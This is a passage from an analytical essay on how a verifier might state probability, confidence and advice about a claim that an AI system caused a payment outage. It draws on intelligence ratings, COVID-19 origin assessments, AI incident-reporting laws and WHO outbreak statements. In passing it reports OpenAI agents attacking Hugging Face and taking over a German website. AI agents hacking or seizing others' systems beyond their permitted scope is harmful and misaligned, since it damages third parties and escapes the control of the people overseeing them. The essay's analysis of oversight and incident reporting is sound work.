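Neither experiment compared the three phrases with the usual single rating of high, moderate or low. The experiments show that people can use the division, but not that it leads to better decisions than a single rating.

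Separating confidence from likelihood answers the critics best on definitions, because each term has a meaning precise enough to calculate, at least in principle. It probably also reduces misreading, since "we have little reliable evidence" is hard to mistake for "this is probably false", but this has not been tested.

The division only partly removes the overlap with likelihood, because reliability still draws on the same evidence. But it shows what is right and wrong in the claim that "almost certainly" and "low confidence" can't go together. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a suspected Syrian reactor. Hayden recalled saying that of course the site was part of a weapons programme, but that the agency couldn't find the programme's other parts, so the judgement came with low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, partly for that reason. Hayden could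 coherently be nearly certain and still report low confidence, because his near-certainty came from background knowledge and he had little direct evidence.

It makes little sense to be nearly certain and also expect to change one's mind. Suppose a verifier gives a claim 97%, and further evidence will either raise that figure to 100% or cut it to 50%. The average of the possible later figures, weighted by their probabilities, must equal 97%; otherwise the verifier should change its estimate now. The chance of a cut to 50% is therefore 6%, because 0.06 × 50 + 0.94 × 100 = 97. "Almost certain, low confidence" can mean that the evidence is thin, but not that the estimate will probably move a lot.

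### Rating the work instead of the evidence

In *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments* (2025), Jeremy Levin, a former intelligence analyst, argues that confidence should describe only how thorough the analysis was, so that it doesn't overlap with likelihood. His sample scheme awards up to four points for each of six factors, including the time available, the diversity of the team and the examination of alternatives. An analyst working alone, quickly and from memory would score close to zero.

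This would let a verifier admit honestly that it had only 36 hours. But the same team produced the estimates for both staging and AI in that time, so both would get much the same score, and legislators would not learn that one is more fragile. Thorough work can also leave a question open. American agencies spent 90 days on the origin of COVID-19 in 2021, with two structured exercises and four rounds of outside review, and most of them still could not go above low confidence. The British tool handles this better because rigour is one of its three categories.

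### How "low confidence" on COVID-19 reached the public

ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) explained what held the agencies back. When analysts compared the available reports with each explanation, they found that most reports fitted both a natural origin and a laboratory accident, and that those which did not were not credible. Three agencies could not choose. By January 2025 the agencies known to have taken a side were:

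| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural | Low (in 2021) |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low |

Agencies with the same confidence rating reached opposite conclusions, which would make no sense if "low confidence" meant "probably false". In 2021 ODNI attributed the differences largely to how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both.

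The "low confidence" label also left out how likely the estimate was to change. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the evidence was weak and opinion was divided, but the estimate was unlikely to change soon. The agencies expected no firmer answer unless they learned exactly how a person caught the virus from an animal, or that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. They thought this would probably need China's cooperation, which they did not expect. Readers who took the label as a reason to wait for more evidence would have waited for years.

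ODNI did not follow its own rule to state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. Its *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered".

The CIA had long declined to take a position on whether COVID-19 came from a lab or from nature. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, its director, William Burns, asked for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. His successor, John Ratcliffe, released the result on 25 January 2025. A spokesperson said the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and that both remained plausible. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the change came from a fresh analysis,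 not new intelligence.

CBS News kept the confidence rating in its headline. The Daily Mail left it out and wrote "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback judged misleading in *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the finding that a laboratory leak was "the most plausible explanation", which fairly described the likelihood but omitted the confidence. He then said the most important thing was to "make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world", as if the question were settled.

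Officials have also left out the ratings. According to ProPublica, a declassified intelligence report in 2023 listed which explanation agencies favoured but not their confidence levels. In June 2026 the office that wrote the rule accused Anthony Fauci, a former head of the US infectious-diseases institute, of funding dangerous research, which he has long rejected. The accusation came in a release titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The accompanying announcement in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* described the Wuhan work as "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak that started the pandemic. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026) pointed out that the agencies had never agreed on this, and that a May 2020 document among those released gave the two explanations equal weight. Few readers would distinguish a press release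 from an intelligence assessment.

These examples show that the press can easily drop a confidence rating, even when it is in the same sentence as the likelihood. They don't show how often this happens, because fact-checkers collect bad headlines. Putting the two in separate sentences prevents one kind of confusion but makes it even easier to quote the likelihood alone. The CIA's wording added to the problem, since "more likely" fits anything from 51% to 99%. This is another reason for a verifier to put the range of reasonable results next to the percentage. A range is not a confidence level, so this follows the American rule, and a journalist who quotes only that sentence will still convey some of the doubt.

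### A form that a verifier can use

A useful statement of confidence gives the rating, the reason for it, what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. American and British standards already cover part of this. ODNI asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, signs that would change their uncertainty. PHIA (2025), the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment, also asks for opportunities to collect such information. Neither asks how much the estimate would change, but the verifier can often work that out in advance.

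In the invented case, the most valuable missing record is a hosting company's copy of the server logs, made before the government could have altered them. Suppose the copy would match the government's version 5% of the time if the government had staged the outage, and 90% of the time under any other explanation. A match would cut the probability of staging from 26% to 2%, and a mismatch would raise it to 77%. On the verifier's figures, the chance of a match is about two in three.

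The copy would also resolve most of the disagreement over the starting figure. Someone who started at 10% for staging would end at 4% after a match, and the gap between that person and the verifier would shrink from 16 points to two.

| Finding | Likelihood | Confidence | Main reason | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged by the claimant | 26% | Low | Depends on a guess about how often governments do this | An outside copy of the logs: to 2% or 77% |
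| AI acting alone | 12% | Moderate | Independent records count against it, but may not cover every route | Proof that the records would miss 60% of such traffic: to 28% |

If no obtainable record would change an estimate much, the verifier should say that too, because it tells legislators that they would gain little by waiting. For staging, the verifier could write:

"There is about a 26% chance that the government staged the outage, and reasonable assumptions give a range of 12% to 42%. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have little basis for judging how often governments stage such events, and this government could have altered the logs it gave us. The hosting company may hold an earlier copy of the logs. If that copy matches the one we were given, our estimate will fall to about 2%, and if it does not, it will rise to about 77%."

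## Deciding when to publish

In the invented case, the verifier's estimate depends on when it publishes. Suppose the government hands over its logs at hour 12 and the telecoms operator's records arrive at hour 30. At hour 12, the verifier would put the chance that an AI system acted alone at 32%. By hour 30, the same method would give 12%. The full forensic examination would give a better figure, but not until weeks after the vote.

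Lawmakers face a similar problem, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma": governments that respond to AI too early may entrench policies that don't work, and those that delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. A verifier can ease the problem by publishing in stages.

### What the verifier must know at each stage

A verifier can publish a holding statement once it knows which claim it is examining, which records it has requested and when it will next report. In the invented case, it could do so at hour 6. OpenAI's update of 29 July 2026 partly served as a holding statement for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research would publish the terms of their engagement, the scope of their evaluation and their findings, but did not say when.

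A provisional finding on the cause should rest on at least one record that the claimant could not have altered. The government's logs alone don't meet that standard. If no outside record arrives before the vote, the verifier should report that, because legislators would want to know that the whole case rests on the government's files. The finding may also be limited to some of the seven questions, such as the extent of the outage.

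The final report should wait until no record the verifier can realistically obtain would change the report's main likelihoods much. The emergency may be over before then. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, an incident counts as "resolved" once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risks. A payments incident could meet a similar test within days, while its cause was still in doubt.

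### Existing deadlines

Several rules already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but most bind the organisation whose system was involved. The exception is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which binds the state that investigates a crash, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency.

The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (2022), sets reporting deadlines for organisations that provide important services. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act (2024) sets deadlines for providers, and sometimes users, of "high-risk" AI systems. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice specifies this deadline in days, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets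 out.

California's SB 53 (reproduced by Counsel Stack) and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced AI models, known as "frontier" models.

| Rule | Who must report | First report due | What it may leave incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 13 | The investigating state | 30 days | The cause |
| NIS2 | The affected organisation | 24 hours | Everything not needed to raise the alarm |
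| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or user | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Anything, if a complete report follows |
| EU code of practice | The developer | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Details that the developer records as missing |
| SB 53 | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The cause; a "short and plain statement" is enough |
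| RAISE Act | The developer | 72 hours | What the developer can't know because an outsider modified the model |

Two of these rules have little or no practical effect yet. An amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had earlier given August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents*). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*).

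Accounts of when New York's 72 hours begin also differ. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start them. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted wording that starts them when the developer determines that one has occurred. Under that wording, a developer could delay its report by putting off the determination. Both pieces were written before the governor signed the final version.

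### What a verifier can take from these rules

None of these rules would reliably get information to the verifier in time. If the payment network's operator were under a rule like NIS2, it would have to send an early warning by hour 24 and state whether it suspected a malicious act. Its initial assessment of severity and impact would not be due until hour 72, a day after the vote. An AI developer in California might have 15 days to report. These deadlines also start only when an organisation learns of the incident, and OpenAI did not know for several days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

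Reporting rules don't cover every incident. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable in Europe, where OpenAI did disclose it to regulators, but that future incidents may not be. In September the European Commission said OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Even when a developer files a report, the public may not see it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. A verifier therefore needs its own power to demand records.

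The rules are more useful as models for the verifier's own statements. NIS2 separates the early warning from the assessment, and the Luxembourg regulator ILR tells organisations that they can send the warning before they can define the impact, and even if the incident may turn out to be insignificant. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code of practice requires developers to record what is missing from a first report. If a verifier lists its missing records in the same way, readers are less likely to mistake a gap for a negative result.

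Aviation is the closest parallel, because its deadline applies to an investigator. Air accident investigators have a month to produce a preliminary report, but it is a report of facts, as a chart in IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) shows. The analysis of causes can wait for the final report, which is due within 12 months if possible. A legislature voting on emergency powers needs a judgement about the cause, and the verifier has to give it within a day and a half.

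### The action threshold

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if that evidence could change what the decision-maker does. To judge whether it could, the decision-maker needs an action threshold, the probability above which a measure is worth taking.

Let *p* be the probability that an AI system acted alone. *C* is how much worse off the country would be for granting the powers if the claim is false, and *L* is how much worse off it would be for refusing them if the claim is true. *L* already accounts for the harm the powers would do even in a real emergency.

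Granting the powers is a mistake only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Refusing them is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Granting is the better choice when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*, and so:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the legislature thinks refusing the powers in a real emergency would do four times as much harm as granting them in a false one. Then *C* is 1, *L* is 4 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. At the verifier's probability of 12%, the expected harm is 0.88 from granting the powers and 0.48 from refusing them, so the legislature should refuse.

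The verifier supplies *p*, but *C* and *L* are political judgements. A legislator who thinks a wrongful refusal would be eight times as harmful as a wrongful grant has a threshold of 11%, and could reasonably vote for the powers on the same evidence. The verifier should print the formula so that legislators can use their own figures. It should also tell them that its 12% estimate ranged from 9% to 28% when it changed its assumptions, and that this range includes the threshold. A measure milder than decree powers would have its own threshold.

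### What waiting is worth

At hour 12 the verifier has only the logs. Of the 1,000 imaginary outages, 250 produce logs like these, and an AI system acted alone in 80 of those. If the legislature granted the powers in all 250, it would do so needlessly in 170, for a total harm of 170. If it refused in all 250, the total harm would be 80 × 4, or 320. The legislature should therefore grant the powers if the logs are the only evidence.

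If it waits for the operator's records, it can choose differently depending on what they show:

| Operator's records | Outages | AI acted alone | Probability | Better choice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from the accused system | 111 | 64 | 58% | Grant | 47 |
| No traffic | 139 | 16 | 12% | Refuse | 64 |

The total harm falls from 170 to 111. That is a reduction of 0.24 for each of the 250 outages, or about a quarter of the harm of granting the powers needlessly. If the legislature could vote at hour 12, it should wait for the records only if the 18-hour delay would do less than 0.24 in harm. Since the vote is not until hour 48, the verifier can wait for the records without delaying the vote.

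By hour 36, the probability that an AI system acted alone is 12%, or odds of 16 to 123. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or about 31 to 123. To reach it, the verifier would need new evidence that is about 1.9 times as probable if an AI system acted alone as if it did not. That is a modest requirement, given that the operator's records shifted the odds by a factor of 3.6 in the other direction.

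Some important records could not raise the probability that an AI system acted alone to the threshold. If the hosting company's copy of the logs matched the government's version, the probability would rise only to 15%, and if it did not match, the probability would fall to 4%. Proof that the operator's records would miss 60% of an AI attacker's traffic would raise it to 28%, which is above the threshold. If the verifier has time to check only one more record before its cut-off, and the legislature cares mainly about this threshold, the verifier should investigate the routes into the network.

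Evidence that arrives after hour 48 can't change the vote, although it could still persuade the legislature to repeal the powers or grant them later. The verifier should therefore keep collecting evidence until hour 36, publish what it has, and save the rest of the investigation for later reports. If legislators are willing to postpone the vote, the verifier can tell them which records are outstanding and how much each could change the estimate.

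### Objections to publishing early

People who have seen one figure tend to stay close to it when they revise their opinion, which psychologists call anchoring. Legislators who read "32%" at hour 12 might still have roughly that figure in mind at the vote, even if the verifier has since cut it to 12%. This is a good reason not to publish a likelihood at hour 12, when an important record is due well before the vote. It is a weaker reason to stay silent until after the vote, because the government's announcement has already given legislators a far more confident anchor. The verifier's analysts may also stick to their first figure, so somebody who hasn't seen it could make a fresh estimate from the full evidence.

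Early publication could also warn a suspect. If a gang attacked the payment network, a statement mentioning server records may prompt it to destroy any that investigators haven't found. The verifier can reduce this danger by securing copies of records before it publishes and by leaving out details such as server names. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes a related safeguard in the Act, which requires providers to inform the authorities before they alter a system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

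Some existing rules protect sensitive material by keeping the whole report private. For example, a state can mark its preliminary report on an air accident as confidential. This would work badly in the invented case because the government is a suspect. A private briefing for ministers would warn them and leave most legislators uninformed. The verifier should send every legislator the same text at the same time, without showing it to ministers first.

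The hardest objection to answer is that investigators who have published a view may start defending it. OpenAI's technical report in August gave the same motive the company had named in July, although Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. That may be an honest disagreement, but an outsider can't easily tell.

A verifier can become less defensive about a provisional finding by publishing in advance what evidence would change its mind. If it has already said how much a matching copy of the logs would lower its estimated probability of staging, it can lower that estimate later without appearing to retreat. It can also plan for revision, as NIS2 does. According to the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, one of the main purposes of the 72-hour notification is to update the early warning. Neither step fully removes the temptation to defend the provisional finding,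 so people who didn't write it should review the final report.

### Fixing publication times in advance

A government that expects the verifier's support will want the finding published before the vote, and one that expects doubts may want it published afterwards. If the verifier hasn't set the publication date in advance, either side can press it to hurry or delay, and the losing side can accuse it of having given in.

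The verifier can avoid much of this by announcing its publication times in the holding statement and keeping to them whatever it finds. In the invented case, it could promise a provisional finding at hour 40, based on evidence received by hour 36, and weekly updates until the final report. Anyone who asked it to move one of those times would then be asking it to break a public promise.

On 7 September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about an event in May, in which thousands of the company's agents allegedly took control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). According to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), neither the Commission nor OpenAI would say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders could not judge whether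 OpenAI had reported "without undue delay".

A verifier that publishes at fixed times can report before it has reached a conclusion. Signatories of the EU code must send updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved. Under Annex 13, a state that can't publish its final report within a year must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. According to ICAO training material, that statement should cover the tests, examinations and interviews carried out so far and their results. But states often miss their deadlines. Only 57% of safety incidents between 2018 and 2023 have a public final report, according to airline industry figures reported by FlightGlobal.

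The schedule needs an exception for immediate danger. Annex 13 has one. If an investigation uncovers something that directly affects safety, the state must send its preliminary report as soon as the information is available, according to IFATCA's *Publication of Final Reports*. If the verifier learned at hour 20 that the attacker was moving into hospital networks, it should warn the hospitals at once, without waiting to establish who or what the attacker was.

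A published schedule can also help a claimant manipulate the process. The government could hand over thousands of pages at hour 35, or withhold an awkward record until hour 37. The verifier can discourage this by listing when it asked for each record and when it received it.

The government might also bring the vote forward to hour 24, before the operator's records arrive. If so, the verifier should publish early and say what it is waiting for: "There is about a 32% chance that an AI system acted alone. We expect the telecoms operator's records in six hours, and they will either raise this figure to about 58% or cut it to about 12%." Legislators with a threshold of 20% could then see that the records might reverse their decision.

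## Giving advice before the cause is known

In the invented case, the verifier thinks there is a 12% chance that an AI system acted alone. Legislators who read that figure will want to know what to do, and some measures can't wait for a better estimate. Public health agencies have the same problem in most new outbreaks, because they have to advise hospitals and travellers before anyone is sure how the disease spreads.

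### What WHO said in January 2020

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. The urgent question was whether people could catch the disease from one another. WHO's answers over the next month are below. Most come from a timeline that WHO (2020) published later. The 5 January statement comes from the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), and the 12 January statement comes from WHO's *COVID-19* (2020).

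| Date in January 2020 | WHO's statement on spread between people |
|---|---|
| 5 | No evidence of significant transmission, according to preliminary information from China |
| 12 | "No clear evidence" of transmission, and no infected health workers |
| 14, press briefing | Limited transmission is "certainly possible" |
| 14, Twitter | Preliminary Chinese investigations have found "no clear evidence" of transmission |
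| 19 | There is evidence of limited transmission (Western Pacific office) |
| 21 | There is very clearly at least some transmission, and infections among health workers strengthen the evidence (Western Pacific office) |
| 22 | The evidence suggests transmission in Wuhan, but its full extent is unknown |
| 30 | WHO declares an international emergency; four countries outside China have evidence of transmission |

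People remember the two messages of 14 January. At the briefing in Geneva, Maria Van Kerkhove, acting head of WHO's emerging diseases unit, said there might be limited transmission, "potentially among families", but it was "very clear right now" that there was no sustained transmission, according to Reuters' *WHO says new China coronavirus could spread, warns hospitals worldwide* (2020). Hours later, according to the Associated Press, WHO posted the tweet, which seemed to backtrack.

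The messages do not strictly contradict each other, since something can be possible without clear evidence for it. But someone who saw only the tweet could easily conclude that the disease did not spread between people. Reuters' *WHO says new China virus could spread, it's warning all hospitals* (2020), in its report on the same day's news, omitted Van Kerkhove's "possible" and said that limited transmission had already happened.

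In private, WHO's staff were much less sure of their information. In a recording of an internal meeting from that month, which the Associated Press obtained, Van Kerkhove said, "We're going on very minimal information." WHO's representative in China, Gauden Galea, said that when the agency asked for specifics, "we could get nothing". WHO cannot investigate an outbreak inside a country without that country's cooperation, so it had little idea how much transmission the Chinese investigators might have missed. Without knowing that, people can conclude little from a "no evidence" statement.

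The tweet attributed the finding to the Chinese authorities, but the notice of 12 January gave it in WHO's own voice and added that WHO was "reassured of the quality of the ongoing investigations". WHO did not disclose in either message that it was still asking for basic data on patients. The finding needed a confidence statement, such as "We have not seen the records that would settle this."

WHO was also answering several questions at once. Mike Ryan, its head of emergencies, later argued that the remaining question was whether the virus was "spreading efficiently at community level", according to The Daily Beast's *Should one tweet decide the future of the World Health Organization*. That fairly describes the hardest question, but the tweet was about any transmission at all. Spread within a household and spread across a city need separate estimates of likelihood and different precautions.

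### Precautions that did not wait for proof

WHO's advice to hospitals was better than its tweet. Between 10 and 12 January, it recommended that health workers protect themselves against infection through droplets and contact when treating patients. WHO (2020) based this on experience with SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, and on how respiratory viruses are known to spread, so the advice didn't depend on proof that this virus was passing between people in Wuhan.

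In its review of the pandemic, *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response praised WHO for alerting countries quickly and acknowledged that WHO had warned of possible transmission. But the panel thought WHO could also have told countries to assume that transmission was happening. For any new respiratory pathogen of this type, the panel saw a case for assuming sustained transmission "unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise". It concluded that WHO and the wider alert system had failed to apply the precautionary principle when they should have.

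According to the panel, WHO had followed its established practice of advising "on the balance of existing evidence". Taken literally, that means acting on a danger once it is more than 50% likely. The panel's rule has a far lower threshold, which makes sense when a missed warning does much more harm than an unnecessary one, as it did here. Associated Press reported that Chinese data compiled later suggest the outbreak grew 100 to 200 times larger between 2 and 30 January.

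The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had the advantage of hindsight, and its companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), warns against treating the right choices as obvious. Some Chinese researchers had thought the virus might resemble MERS, which does not spread easily between people. If they had been right, countries around the world would have caused a lot of needless disruption by assuming transmission. Better advice in mid-January might also have changed little, since most countries did not respond forcefully even after WHO declared an emergency.

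Another defence of WHO is that it depended on China for information. Experts told Associated Press that if WHO had been more confrontational, it might have received nothing. This explains some of its public praise for China, but it is a weaker reason for withholding precautionary advice, because WHO could have said "Assume that it spreads until we know more" without accusing anyone of hiding anything. In the invented case, the verifier can likewise recommend precautions without first deciding whether the government has falsified its logs.

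WHO's alarm system made caution harder because it allowed only two answers, emergency or no emergency. When the emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January, its members split evenly. According to WHO, several thought they had too little information for such a binary decision. A week later the committee recommended declaring an emergency. A single alarm sets one threshold for all the measures that might follow, even if they differ widely. A verifier can avoid this problem by considering each proposed measure separately.

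### Probability, impact and confidence

Health agencies have formal methods for judging a threat on weak evidence. Under WHO's manual for rapid risk assessment, a team judges how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, combines the two into a level of risk, and records its confidence in the result. The EU's European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) similarly combines the probability of infection or spread with its impact, and considers the quality of the evidence separately.

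The separation matters because the same risk rating can describe very different situations. A common cold spreading through a school and a rare but deadly infection on one ward might both be rated a "moderate" risk, the first because it is likely and the second because it is serious. In the invented case, an AI system loose in the payment network is improbable but would be very harmful. If the verifier reported only a "high risk", many legislators would assume that the government's claim was probably true. They need the 12% probability, the possible damage and the moderate confidence stated separately.

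In 2021 Public Health England applied this idea in its briefings on new coronavirus variants. Each briefing had separate rows for questions such as how easily the variant spread, how ill it made people and how well vaccines worked against it. Each row had a colour for the level of concern and its own confidence rating. In June 2021 the agency had high confidence that the Delta variant spread more easily than the earlier Alpha variant, but less confidence that it caused more severe illness. One overall rating would have overstated the evidence on severity or understated the evidence on spread. A verifier could use the same layout for its seven questions.

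Official guidance also favours admitting doubt. WHO's 2017 guideline on communicating risk in emergencies recommends that authorities tell the public explicitly what they know and don't know at the time. The crisis communication manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises officials to acknowledge uncertainty, explain how they are trying to reduce it, and give people something useful to do. WHO's tweet of 14 January fell short of this advice because it did not mention how little evidence WHO had seen and gave readers nothing to do.

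### The hantavirus outbreak of 2026

WHO separated findings from advice more successfully in its statements about a smaller outbreak in 2026. On 2 May, the United Kingdom told WHO about severe respiratory illness aboard the MV Hondius, a Dutch cruise ship. The cause was Andes virus, a South American hantavirus that people usually catch from rodents but can occasionally catch from each other.

WHO published the first public notice, *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), two days later. It updated the notice on 8 May and again on 13 May. The last notice was WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026).

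| Date in 2026 | Cases | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 7 (2 confirmed) | Three people have died; the global risk is low |
| 8 May | 8 (6 confirmed) | The first patient probably caught the virus in Argentina before boarding; evidence points to later spread between people on the ship |
| 13 May | 11 (8 confirmed) | Near-identical virus sequences support the view that it spread on board |
| 2 July | 13 (12 confirmed) | All contacts have completed 42 days of follow-up, and no further transmission is expected |

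The notices of 8 and 13 May present the risk assessment and the advice under separate headings, each with its own reasons. WHO judged the risk to be moderate for the ship and low for the world. Its reasons covered both probability, such as the virus's usual need for prolonged close contact, and impact, such as a death rate of up to 40–50% and the passengers' average age of 65. WHO did not rate its confidence separately, so the British variant briefings were clearer in that respect.

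WHO then advised countries to quarantine high-risk contacts, such as cabin mates, for 42 days after their last exposure, because people are most infectious early in the illness and WHO could not entirely rule out that they might infect others before having symptoms. It advised low-risk contacts only to watch for symptoms, and opposed restrictions on travel or trade. The disease would be just as dangerous for both groups, but low-risk contacts were less likely to have caught it, so quarantining them for 42 days was not worth the burden.

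Five days later the evidence for spread on board was stronger, but the advice on quarantine was the same because it had never depended on certainty. When negative tests weakened the evidence that one suspected patient was infected, WHO removed that person from its count, but monitoring continued in case symptoms appeared later.

WHO was also more careful about reassurance than it had been in 2020. On 7 May Abdirahman Mahamud, of its emergencies programme, said there was no sign that a pandemic was beginning. WHO's reasoning, according to Global Issues' *Hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not ‘another COVID’, WHO says* (2026), was that the infections had followed prolonged close contact in a confined space, as in a limited outbreak in Argentina in 2018–2019. WHO had an easier task this time because the virus was known and past outbreaks provided a base rate.

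According to WHO, health authorities in 32 countries, territories and areas were following more than 600 contacts by 22 May, 53% of them high-risk. Every confirmed case was in someone who had travelled on the ship. WHO took this as proof that the measures had interrupted transmission. They may well have done, but the result would look the same if the virus had been about to die out anyway. The fact that most people in quarantine never fell ill is also little help in judging the advice, because a precaution with a low threshold will usually prove unnecessary.

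### Writing findings and advice separately

A verifier should put its findings and advice in separate paragraphs, with separate reasons for each. Findings rest on evidence, but advice also depends on what a measure would cost, what harm it could prevent and how easy it would be to reverse.

The alternative is a sentence such as "Because AI involvement cannot be excluded, ministers should disconnect the system." This gives neither a probability nor a reason for choosing that measure. Separated, the two parts might read:

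"There is about a 12% chance that an AI system acted alone. The telecoms operator's records show no traffic from the accused system, though they may not cover every route into the network."

"We advise disconnecting the suspected system from the payment network for seven days. A short disconnection would do little damage if the system is not the cause, but leaving it connected could allow it to spread or destroy records if it is."

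This also removes a verifier's temptation to overstate the probability of an AI attack in order to get the system disconnected. The temptation arises because advice to act on a claim that is probably false can sound contradictory, even though it isn't. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings even if they think it is a false alarm.

The verifier can then revise one part without the other. WHO routinely revises its advice this way, most recently on 27 November 2026, when it updated its recommendations for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (WHO, 2026).

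### What a 12% chance supports

Disconnecting a system that didn't cause the emergency would lose its operator a few days' business. Suppose the legislature thinks leaving a system that did cause it connected would be 19 times as harmful. The threshold, using the formula in the previous section, is then 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. If the probability that the system caused the emergency is 12%, the expected harm is 0.88 from disconnecting it and 0.12 × 19, or 2.28, from leaving it connected, so disconnecting it is clearly better.

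Granting sweeping emergency powers requires a much higher probability. The earlier example set the threshold at 20%, but it assumed that legislators had to choose between the powers and doing nothing. Refusing the powers is less dangerous once somebody has disconnected the accused system. If wrongly refusing them then does as much harm as wrongly granting them, instead of four times as much, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

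The same method works for other measures:

| Measure | Harm of omitting it if the claim is true, compared with taking it if the claim is false | Threshold | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order companies to preserve their records | 99 times | 1% | Supported |
| Disconnect the accused system | 19 times | 5% | Supported |
| Take every AI system at the payment companies offline | 3 times | 25% | Not supported, but close enough to check |
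| Grant the emergency powers, with the accused system already disconnected | Equal | 50% | Not supported |

When the verifier tested its assumptions, its estimate ranged from 9% to 28%. That whole range is above 5% and below 50%, so the conclusions about disconnecting the system and granting the powers don't change. The conclusion about taking every AI system offline could change, because 28% is just over the threshold for that measure. Before rejecting it, legislators should ask whether the operator's records could have missed the traffic.

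As early as hour 12, the verifier could have advised disconnecting the system. It then had only the government's logs and an estimate of 32%, which it had good reason not to publish. But it could have given this advice without publishing a likelihood, because disconnecting made sense at 32%, at 12% and at the 10% the calculation started from.

The 12% understates the case for disconnection, because a gang might have used the accused system to attack the network, and disconnecting it would stop the gang too. Supporters of the emergency powers could similarly point to the 55% chance that either a gang or an AI system acting alone stopped the payments. But the police already have powers to pursue a gang, so refusing new ones would do less harm if a gang was responsible, and the threshold would therefore be higher than 50%.

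Staging also affects the threshold for granting the powers, because granting them to a government that staged the outage would be worse than granting them to one that made an honest mistake. By the verifier's figures, if the claim is false, there is about a 30% chance that the government staged the outage. If granting the powers is five times as harmful after staging as after a mistake, the average harm of a wrongful grant is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2, and the threshold becomes 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or 69%. A legislator deciding whether to grant AI powers therefore has good reason to read the finding on staging.

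### Should a verifier advise at all?

All these thresholds depend on invented judgements about harm. A real verifier would need a source for real ones, and many people would reasonably object if an unelected body supplied them.

The first reason to give advice is that legislators have little time. Those who receive the finding at hour 40 have eight hours before they vote, and few of them will have worked with thresholds before. They may also not know which measures are available. If the verifier's engineers know that somebody could disconnect the accused system within minutes but don't say so, legislators may think their only options are the government's proposal or doing nothing. The panel blamed the weak response to COVID-19 in February 2020 partly on countries not knowing how to respond. But WHO had given advice with its declaration in January, and most countries seem to have missed the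 message.

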